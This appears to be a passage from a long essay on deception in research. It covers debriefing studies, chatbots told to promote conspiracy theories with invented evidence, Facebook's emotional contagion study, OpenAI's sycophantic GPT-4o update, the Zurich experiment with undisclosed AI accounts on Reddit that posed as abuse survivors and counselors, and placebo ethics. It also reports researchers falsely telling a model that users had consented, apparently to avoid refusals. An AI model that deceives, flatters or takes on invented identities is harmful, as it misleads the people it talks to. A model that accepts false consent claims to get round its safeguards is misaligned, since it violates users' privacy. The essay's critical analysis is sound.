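Debriefing can fail to help, or can bring bad news, so a researcher might ask whether to do it at all. McCambridge (2013) considers this question in *A case study of the use of deception in brief intervention research*, using three online trials of short programs to reduce drinking. Thousands of university students joined these trials by answering an email. The researchers hid what they were doing because people who know they are in a trial may drink differently, or report their drinking differently.

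In a Swedish trial of this type, students got emails about their drinking that looked like routine messages from the student health service. The researchers later invited them to a "seemingly unrelated" survey, which was the trial's follow-up. The trial report, *Effectiveness of a Proactive Mail-Based Alcohol Internet Intervention for University Students*, says that nobody explained the true nature of the study at that point and that a regional ethics committee had approved the plan.

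*How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Wilson, 2012) reports how many participants in a New Zealand study paid attention to their debriefing. The researchers had given almost 12,000 students the same information about alcohol, but one of three false or incomplete accounts of the study, to test whether the account affected their drinking. They found that it didn't. They then emailed half the students an explanation and the other half a link to it. Only 24.2% of the second group opened the link, so about three-quarters of that group never received the explanation, and half of those who did had the page open for 36 seconds or less.

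McCambridge and colleagues had worried that debriefing might do harm by revealing a violation of rights that participants would never have noticed. They found no sign of this, and the universities received no complaints. But most of the students who got the link never read the explanation, so they wouldn't have known there was anything to complain about. The researchers also cite a 1994 survey in which about 70% of students took a broadly practical view of such violations and about 30% might be offended, though a researcher who doesn't debrief participants can't tell which of them would be offended.

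One worry about debriefing is that it makes students wary of future research, and there is some evidence for this. When researchers repeated an earlier deception experiment and told only half the participants about the deception immediately, that half became more suspicious, and the effect lasted three months. This is bad for science, but I doubt it harmed the participants, who now had a more accurate idea of what psychologists sometimes do.

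The American Common Rule requires an explanation afterwards only when that is "appropriate", which leaves much to the ethics committee's judgment. *Deceiving Without Debriefing* (2013), a reply to McCambridge and his co-authors in the American Journal of Bioethics, accordingly treats deception without debriefing as permissible if it meets the other requirements.

Staying silent about a deception is easiest to defend when the truth would hurt and the false belief won't affect what the person does. A student who wrongly thinks she was in a control group two years ago is unlikely to act on that belief. Silence is much harder to defend if someone might rely on the belief, as students in the suicide-note experiment might have if they were thinking about becoming counselors. Researchers are also poorly placed to decide whether to stay silent, because silence spares them complaints and protects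 their future studies. McCambridge and colleagues call the violation of informed consent "a profound harm in itself". If they are right, deceived participants are harmed even if they never find out.

### Chatbots that mislead people and then correct them

Researchers have recently tested debriefing on false beliefs that AI systems created. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it. In three of the experiments, the researchers also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

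The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model without its safeguards. Average belief in the theory began at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it.

The researchers then corrected everyone they had misled. Participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier transcript and the instructions behind it and was told to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the experiment with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points in the first conversation and ended 3.2 points below its starting level after the correction. One participant in that experiment began 49% confident that the government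 sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, was 99% confident after the first conversation, and was 10% confident after the correction.

On average, none of the added belief remained. This is a much better result than ordinary debriefing achieved in the suicide-note experiment. The method was close to the one that worked for Greenspan and Loftus, since it dealt with the false claims one by one. But Greenspan and Loftus waited a week before the final rating, while these participants gave theirs immediately after the correction, when they had just confirmed that they had probably been misled and could guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

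Some effect of the deception may also have survived. In the first experiment, people who heard only the arguments against a theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, while those whom the chatbot misled and then corrected ended 5.8 points below. In the second experiment the figures were 12.9 and 3.2. The comparison is imperfect because the correcting chatbot had to rebut particular claims rather than argue against the whole theory. Still, I would expect the two groups to end up closer together if the misleading conversation had no lasting effect.

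The misleading conversations also increased belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. Costello and colleagues measured this belief before and after the first conversation but not after the correction, so the correction may not have reversed the increase.

It is also unclear how well corrections work outside experiments like these. In December 2025, psychologists were still arguing about a review of research on correcting false claims about science. Critics maintained that the corrections work, while Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their more pessimistic analysis in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

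The hardest beliefs to correct may be those that rest on true statements. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Only 5.9% of its claims supporting the conspiracy theories were clearly false, and belief rose by just 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. But in the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations, in which the chatbot chose suggestive facts and left out the context, raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points.

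When a chatbot misleads a person by selecting mostly true claims, rebutting the false ones does little to help. The person needs to know what the chatbot left out and how the selection misled them, which is closer to the process debriefing used in 1975.

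## Facebook's emotional contagion study and companies that experiment on users

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw on its site to find out whether moods spread between friends online. It didn't ask them first or tell them afterwards. A university psychologist would normally have needed an ethics committee's approval for this, but Facebook didn't, and the companies that now run chatbots mostly don't either.

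### The experiment

Facebook's News Feed shows each person a selection of their friends' posts, chosen by an algorithm. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the researchers changed that selection. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student.

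The researchers used software that counts emotional words, and classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the person loaded the feed. A second group lost negative posts in the same way, and two control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The missing posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

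The researchers then ran the software on the about 122 million words that the users themselves wrote that week. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words (down 0.1 percentage points compared with their control group) and slightly more negative ones (up 0.04). People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words (down 0.07) and more positive ones (up 0.06).

A drop of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word in every thousand. The average participant wrote about 200 words, so the drop amounts to roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. Psychologists often measure effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of scores within them, and call 0.2 small. The largest effect in the study was 0.02 and the smallest was 0.001.

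Kramer and his colleagues argued that even an effect size of 0.001 matters at Facebook's scale, since in early 2013 it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point about the total, but it doesn't show whether anyone was hurt. The paper gives only averages, which could come from everybody writing a little more gloomily or from a few people becoming much gloomier. Facebook has also acknowledged that minors may have been among the users. Word choice is an imperfect guide to mood, because people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different.

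The study found a larger effect on how much people wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, which a company that sells advertising would want to know.

Whether Facebook deceived anyone is debatable. It withheld posts for the study, but the News Feed always leaves posts out, so users who took it for a complete picture of their friends' lives were already mistaken. The dating site OkCupid is harder to defend. In 2014 it revealed that it had told some pairs of users they were good matches when its algorithm predicted the opposite.

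### How the study avoided review

The Common Rule applies mainly to federally funded research. Facebook had no federal funding for this work and had never promised to follow the rule. Cornell had promised to apply it to all its research on people, regardless of funding. But the university decided that Hancock was not "directly engaged in human research" because he had seen only results, never user data, so its ethics committee did not need to review the study.

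*Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on the law professor James Grimmelmann's blog The Laboratorium, compares the participants' statements. Cornell said its researchers only took part in initial discussions, analysed results and helped write the paper, but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), said she had been worried about the ethics, but the authors had told her Cornell's committee had approved the study, and she didn't think the journal should second-guess the committee. The committee had not approved it, and a former Facebook data scientist said the company had no review board at the time. So it seems nobody outside the project weighed its risks before it ran.

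Cornell's decision had some basis in federal guidance from 2008, which generally treats an institution as engaged in research on people when its staff intervene with them, obtain their consent or obtain identifiable private information about them. Helping to design a study and write it up isn't enough to count. If Cornell read the guidance correctly, the gap in oversight comes from the rule itself.

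"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" also claimed that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts when opening an account, and that this amounted to informed consent. The policy in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research". Facebook added it four months after the experiment, according to a Forbes report listed by The Laboratorium. Even the later wording did not describe any study or give users a way to decline, so it falls far short of informed consent.

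In July 2014 the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a notice by its editor-in-chief, Verma. He accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the editors' decision to publish was reasonable, but he found it "a matter of concern" that Facebook may not have fully respected informed consent and the right to opt out. The journal didn't retract the paper.

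### Review avoidance and the "A/B illusion"

In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) calls "IRB laundering" the most pressing danger. This is when a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one to escape both review and informed consent. If Cornell's reasoning is right, any professor could design an experiment that a committee would reject, find a company willing to run it, and write up the results. Grimmelmann worries that the existing system would unravel.

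The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris defended some company experiments in the New York Times in 2015. Companies constantly change things that affect people without asking them. Meyer and Chabris imagine a chief executive who suspects that her employees would save more for retirement if their annual letter told them what colleagues of their age were saving. She could send the new letter to everyone without testing it, and nobody would mind. If she sends it to a random half to see whether it works, people may feel that she has experimented on them, even though each employee gets a letter that she could have sent to everyone without objection. Meyer calls this reaction the "A/B illusion", after A/B tests, in which a company shows users different versions of something and compares the results.

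In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer limits her claim to low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people subject to it, where asking for consent would spoil the results. She also wants somebody less invested in the experiment to review it beforehand, and she thinks the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought review and debriefed the users. She and Grimmelmann therefore disagree more about whether the experiment itself was suspect than about the safeguards.

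Meyer's argument partly supports Facebook. Some psychologists had suggested that seeing friends' happy posts makes people miserable, and she thinks a company with evidence that its product may be hurting people has a duty to find out whether it is. But her argument works only if the company could acceptably have given either version of its product to everyone. Facebook would have struggled to defend hiding cheerful posts from all its users to see whether they became sadder.

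### Experiments on attitudes to experiments

Meyer, Chabris and others then tested whether the illusion is real. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that he put up posters, and some that he ran an experiment to compare the two. On a 1-to-5 scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

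The researchers found the same pattern in most of the other areas they tried, and among health care workers. In the four studies where they classified people's reasons, 18% of those judging an experiment complained that nobody had obtained consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those judging a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked the patients in that case either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected to the statistics. Suppose a restaurant tests a dessert with dairy against one with peanuts. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the test, though only 30% object to each dessert and nobody dislikes experiments. They argued that an experiment should be compared with the option each person likes least. When they reanalysed seven of the scenarios this way, using an estimate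 of the correlation between individuals' ratings of the two policies, the experiments scored 3.48 and the worst options 3.44. In *Critical Condition*, a separate set of six studies, they found that people accepted experiments involving deception and no consent as long as they accepted every policy being tested.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked each of 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment's average rating was lower than the average rating people gave their own least-favored policy. Overall, 37% of participants rated the experiment below both policies. When asked to rank the three options, however, 44% put the experiment last and 37% put it first.

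Later work hasn't settled whether people are generally averse to experiments. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported seven replications with 5,200 people and concluded that there was no general aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, pointed out that the one exact replication did reproduce the effect. The other six changed so many details at once that nobody could tell which one mattered. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both of the options it compared, and between 6% and 35% rated it above both. Aversion was weakest for trials of COVID drugs and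 vaccines, perhaps because people didn't assume that doctors already knew the answer.

The aversion therefore looks real in some settings, but it varies a lot with the wording and the subject. It also doesn't explain much of the anger at Facebook and OkCupid. Dietvorst and colleagues think people disliked those experiments because of what the companies did to users, such as lying to them about a match, and that seems right.

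There is little direct evidence on what users will accept. In a July 2014 survey by Stuart Schechter and Cristian Bravo-Lillo of Microsoft Research, 57% of respondents who knew about the Facebook study said they wouldn't want someone they cared about included in it. People worry less about researchers reading what they have posted. *Who Tweets?* cites a pilot survey of 255 people in which 82% had little or no concern about university researchers using their social media information. Researchers have studied that concern more than attitudes to experiments. *Attitudes Toward the Ethics of Research Using Social Media*, a systematic review, found that none of the studies it covered had asked about manipulating what users see.

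### What changed at Facebook, and in the law

In October 2014 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced new research rules. He conceded that the company should have considered answering the question without an experiment, in effect admitting that it had skipped the necessity test. A panel of senior staff would now look more closely at studies of particular groups or of deeply personal matters such as emotions. In 2016 two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described a standing review group of five, all from inside the company. Facebook didn't promise to ask users for consent or to tell them afterwards.

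A panel like this can catch a careless proposal, and its members know the product well, but they work for the company that wants the results. American ethics committees must include at least one member with no other tie to the institution and one who isn't a scientist. Meyer considers this one of their main advantages over a board of insiders, though she grants that one person often fills both roles and may have little influence.

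American law has changed very little for companies. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule didn't extend it to privately funded research. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A privacy group, a senator and two law professors wrote to it about the study in 2014, but it brought no case.

The law professors, Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, also turned to Maryland law, which requires research on people to follow the federal rules whoever pays for it. According to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*, they told the state's attorney general that Facebook and OkCupid had broken the law, and both companies denied it. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users* was skeptical of their reading, which could bring a great deal of ordinary product testing under the law. In 2019 Senator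 Mark Warner, who had written to the trade commission in 2014, co-sponsored a bill that would have required large platforms to get informed consent for behavioral experiments and set up independent review boards, but Congress didn't pass it.

The European Union has gone further for AI. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban would cover a chatbot built to trick people into ruinous decisions, but probably not an experiment like Facebook's, which made some users' feeds slightly more negative for a week.

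*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests. It suggests that researchers studying sensitive topics test messages on their own websites, where they can get consent or debrief people. Researchers can do this without waiting for new law.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, fed people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. On May 2, the company said one probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor answers that agree with the user.

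Only OpenAI and the testers it chose had reviewed the update. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

Users learned little beforehand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an improvement in the model's "intelligence and personality", and the company later admitted that its release notes hadn't said enough about the changes. OpenAI's explanation was prompt and frank compared with Milgram's, which came almost a year late. But it appeared on the company's website, so someone who had quit a job after the chatbot praised the idea would have had to come across it there.

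Nobody seems to have intended this, so by the usual definition it wasn't deception. The Common Rule wouldn't have applied even if OpenAI had been a university, because it covers only research, and a product update isn't designed to produce knowledge for others to use. Facebook's study counted as research partly because its authors meant to publish it, and the public found out about it through the published paper. A company that keeps its results private avoids both being classed as doing research and the public anger.

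The episode exposes a weakness in the case for A/B testing. OpenAI tested its change on a few people before giving it to everyone, as Meyer would recommend, but the test measured whether users liked the new version, which favors flattery. A test protects users only if it measures something that matters to them beyond the next few minutes and a bad result can stop the launch. OpenAI later said it would treat behavior problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let users opt in to early testing. Opting in is a form of advance consent, though the company still decides what to test and when to stop.

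Users made a similar complaint that September, when some who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering their more emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive messages to models it thought would handle them more carefully, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI had announced the plan earlier that month and meant it to protect users. Still, people who pick a model will assume it is the one replying, and few would think to ask.

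Some chatbot research is done with participants' consent. In a four-week trial published in March 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 volunteers to different ways of using ChatGPT and measured their loneliness and emotional dependence. An ethics committee approved the trial. But a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the largest in Facebook's study, and millions in each to detect the smallest. Few researchers could recruit that many volunteers, so companies that already have the users are best able to measure small effects on them.

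## The Zurich experiment with undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments arguing with people in a Reddit forum that bans undisclosed AI, to find out how often AI could change someone's mind. Unlike Facebook, which ran its experiment without any outside review, they consulted an ethics committee first. The committee had serious reservations, and the researchers went ahead without acting on all of them.

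The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost 4 million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its author a "delta" (∆). Deltas gave the researchers an existing measure of persuasion among people who had chosen to argue.

### How the accounts worked

The researchers left their names off their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which describes a process with six steps:

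1. A language model screened out posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023, because the models in the study had no such knowledge.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and readability.
3. In one condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
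4. Models drafted 16 replies to the post.
5. Another model judged the drafts against each other in a knockout tournament.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the original post and never less than 10.

The researchers said that one of them read every comment to make sure that it was not harmful or unethical.

In the "generic" condition, the models received only the post. In the "personalized" condition, they also received the guesses about the poster. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on past comments that had won deltas.

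The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. The table gives the share of comments that won a delta, with the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the data.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
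| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personalization made almost no difference. If the three groups were about equal in size, the personalized replies received roughly two more deltas than the generic ones, which could easily be chance. So the researchers gained nothing measurable from profiling people, which was among the most intrusive things they did.

### Why the human baseline may mislead

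The 3% figure covers direct replies to a post, which under the forum's rules must challenge the poster's view. The researchers also credited human commenters with any delta awarded in the thread that followed. Both choices are fair to the humans, but their average still includes quick two-line replies, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts.

The researchers knew this and also compared their results with the records of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized replies did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of a smaller group of experts who had earned at least 30 deltas.

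The AI answered only posts that suited its knowledge, and the draft does not say whether the researchers screened the posts behind the human figure in the same way, or whether they dropped deleted posts from both the AI and human figures. Deletions could matter a lot, since people may have been more likely to delete discussions they found unpleasant. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, add that the researchers had no control for other bots on the forum, so some of the "people" they persuaded may have been AI too. A delta also shows only that someone acknowledged a good argument that day, and may be weak evidence of what they believed a month later.

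The most serious problem is that the AI's comments often drew on invented personal experiences, while most people arguing online can draw only on their own lives. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from the effect of its invented stories.

### The invented identities

One AI account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape who was 15 when a 22-year-old woman targeted him. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces the comment, which also describes him as "not especially traumatized". A reader with a similar past might have compared his own reaction with one that a language model had made up.

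Another account wrote "as a Black man" to criticize the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit Mods Accuse AI Researchers Of Impersonating Sexual Assault Victims* quotes the moderators' list, which also includes accounts claiming to be a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

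It is doubtful whether a language model believes anything, so its false statements may not count as lies. But according to the draft, a researcher read each comment before it was posted. If so, that researcher knew that no such survivor or counselor existed, and the lies were the researchers' own.

The draft mentions the check for harmful content but not the false identities. The check was weak, and the only person who saw each comment before it was posted belonged to the team that wanted the data. The researchers later insisted that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to a journalist writing in the AI Incident Database, but The Decoder reports that one of their accounts argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

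### An ethics committee that could only advise

The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debates about values. The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

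The researchers broke those rules and did not tell users about the experiment until they had collected the data. The draft paper says that the university's ethics committee had approved the study but omits the committee's advice. The Facebook researchers could at least cite terms of use that their users had accepted, whereas Reddit's terms prohibited the Zurich experiment.

A university spokesperson told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers*, that the ethics committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding". The committee's rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), also describe an advisory role. The committee examines a project when its leader applies, then gives an opinion that is favorable, unfavorable, or favorable on conditions.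 Under the same rules, research is ethically acceptable only if it follows the American Psychological Association's code and the Swiss Psychological Society's guidelines. So the faculty had adopted a demanding standard on deception, but its committee could only advise researchers to meet it.

Swiss law is stricter about medical research. According to the University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), researchers studying human illness or the workings of the body must apply to a committee run by the canton (the Swiss equivalent of a state). An experiment on whether a chatbot could relieve depression would normally go to that committee, while one on whether it could change someone's politics would normally stay with the faculty's committee.

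The moderators also complained that the committee had reviewed "values based arguments" and that the researchers then switched to personalized, fine-tuned ones without going back to it. Under the committee's rules, researchers "should" submit a change for review if it means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on the faculty's checklist of ethical risks. The current checklist asks, for example, whether people will take part without knowing it and whether researchers will mislead them. For a secret experiment, the answer to both is already "yes", so researchers could make it much more intrusive without changing either answer. The 2025 guide leaves it to the researchers to check whether a change needs review.

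Even a committee with the power to stop the study might have missed the worst of the deception. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let people withdraw their data, but admits she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist. A psychologist who hires an actor can show a committee the script, but here the models wrote something new for every post. A committee would have had to specify in advance what the comments must never claim, then have an independent reader check them as they appeared.

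### The warning and what followed

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting their data. After more than a month of exchanges, the moderators told the forum's users on April 26, 2025, and published a list of the accounts so people could check whether they had argued with one.

The moderators had complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher. It said that blocking publication was outside its remit and would be disproportionate, because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed about the risks and pointed to users' reactions as evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's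 Citizens and Technology Lab worried about the effect on the forum, since people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop arguing.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. According to Alpert and Adams, it had removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, though the order of events is unclear. The draft's claim that users never voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments therefore needs qualifying, since Reddit's own systems evidently caught some of the accounts.

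Within days the university announced that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. It also said the ethics committee would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. By late May the researchers had apologized, and Reddit was doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

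Losing a publication is a real penalty for an academic, though copies of the draft were already circulating. It would not matter to a political campaign or a company that wanted the results for its own use.

The faculty's later documents deal with several of the failures. The 2025 guide says that researchers must tell participants about a deception as soon as data collection ends. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), a list of tips for applicants, adds that this also applies online and, where possible, to participants who drop out early. The university's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (spring 2026) asks whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform its participants belong to. The notes to that question say that researchers often need to work with the community's representatives, but may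 depart from the community's rules if they weigh and justify the departure. If a researcher answers "yes" to any question about risk, the checklist says only that an application to the committee is "recommended".

### Whether the deception was necessary

The Swiss Psychological Society's guidelines contain much the same necessity test as the American code. The moderators argued that OpenAI had already found an honest alternative when it tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView. According to Alpert and Adams, recruited testers judged the arguments, so nobody had to mislead the forum's users.

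The researchers replied, in effect, that earlier studies had addressed a different question. Those studies took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew they were being observed, whereas the researchers wanted to know what happens when people argue in their own time about views they actually hold. They believed the importance of the subject justified breaking the forum's rules.

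Their doubts about artificial settings look better supported now than in 2025. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world.

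But Kalla measured this in people who were taking part in a study. The chatbot hid its purpose, which was still deceptive, but nobody had to pose as a rape survivor on a public forum. A Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds is also much closer to Kalla's open conversation than to ordinary life. The Zurich results therefore provide little evidence about people who have not asked to be persuaded, although they are the people most at risk from covert campaigns.

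Researchers have also found honest ways to compare AI with human persuaders. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. It seems to have won mainly by producing more information faster, since coached experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length. So the Zurich draft was probably right that AI can out-argue most people, but Hackenburg and colleagues had far better evidence and did not need to experiment on unsuspecting people.

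The necessity test is more useful when applied to each part of a deception separately. If the question was how people respond to AI that they take for human, the researchers had to hide from posters that an AI was writing, but they could have told the moderators about the study. The moderators say they would have refused, but they also work with researchers who approach them first, and expecting a refusal is not a scientific reason for not asking. The invented biographies were also unnecessary, and the results would have been easier to interpret without them. Generic replies, written without profiling the users, did about as well as personalized ones.

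Zurich's committee may struggle to apply the test this closely. Under the 2025 tips, applicants should leave out detailed scientific descriptions because the committee checks only minimum ethical standards. Without those descriptions, the committee would find it hard to judge whether another method would have worked.

### What the researchers told the model

The researchers also gave false information to the model that profiled users. In its instructions, which they published, they told it that the users had consented and were sharing their data willingly, and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented. Alpert and Adams think the purpose was to get around the models' safety restrictions. The models might have done the work without the false claim, but its only obvious use was to keep them from refusing.

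Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, which can protect the public from the people who operate the models. When Costello and colleagues told several models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. That request was clearly objectionable in itself, whereas guessing someone's age and politics from their posts is acceptable with their permission and intrusive without it. The model in the Zurich experiment had no evidence of permission except the operator's claim.

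A human research assistant could have asked to see the consent forms. She might have noticed that nobody on the team had contacted the users, and she could have gone to the committee. A model that receives one user's history and a set of instructions can do little of this. It could treat "do not worry about ethical implications" as a warning sign, but a researcher who lied more carefully would leave that phrase out. If the model refused whenever it could not verify consent, it would also turn away honest researchers, whose instructions would look the same.

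A developer could ask for evidence before allowing this kind of profiling, such as an approval that it can confirm with the university. Even that might have failed in Zurich, because the researchers could have produced a genuine committee opinion on a plan they had since changed.

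## Open-label placebo trials and whether doctors need to deceive

The Zurich researchers believed they had to hide the AI to learn how people respond to its arguments. Doctors who prescribe placebos have long made a similar claim, that an inert pill helps only patients who think it is a drug. Henry Beecher, a Harvard anesthesiologist who helped pioneer placebo research, held that a placebo works only "as long as it is not detected as a placebo", according to *Patients’ experiences treated with open-label placebo versus double-blind placebo* (Haas, Ongaro and colleagues, 2022). If Beecher was right, doctors have to mislead patients to give them this benefit. Since 2010, researchers have tested his view in dozens of trials of open-label placebos, which are inert treatments that patients know are inert.

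### Placebos in ordinary practice

*Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010) cites a national survey of American internists and rheumatologists in which about half prescribed, purely as placebos, treatments that they thought had no specific effect on the patient's condition. According to American Medical News (2012), doctors in that 2008 survey most often used over-the-counter painkillers (41%) and vitamins (38%), then sedatives and antibiotics (13% each). Few used saline (3%) or sugar pills (2%). In a British survey, 77% of general practitioners used placebos regularly.

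Only 5% of the American doctors said they told patients that these treatments were placebos. Most (68%) described them as medicine that might help but was not typically used for the patient's condition. This is close to paltering. The doctor may sincerely think a vitamin could help by raising the patient's hopes, but the patient will assume that the vitamin itself does something. Sedatives and antibiotics also have side effects, so some of these patients ran a risk without knowing why.

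In 2006 the ethics council of the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a rule against giving placebos without the patient's knowledge. Doctors protested at length, which Patient Care took as a sign that the practice was common. Relias Media's *Placebo therapy without patient consent unethical* reports testimony that telling patients "would nullify the placebo effect". The AMA's delegates sent the proposal back to the council, but the AMA adopted a rule that November.

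The current version, Opinion 2.1.4 of the AMA's code of ethics, allows a doctor to use a placebo for diagnosis or treatment only if she does three things:

- She enlists the patient's cooperation, by explaining that comparing different medications, including a placebo, can help them understand the condition.
- She gets the patient's general consent to a placebo, though she need not say exactly when she will give it.
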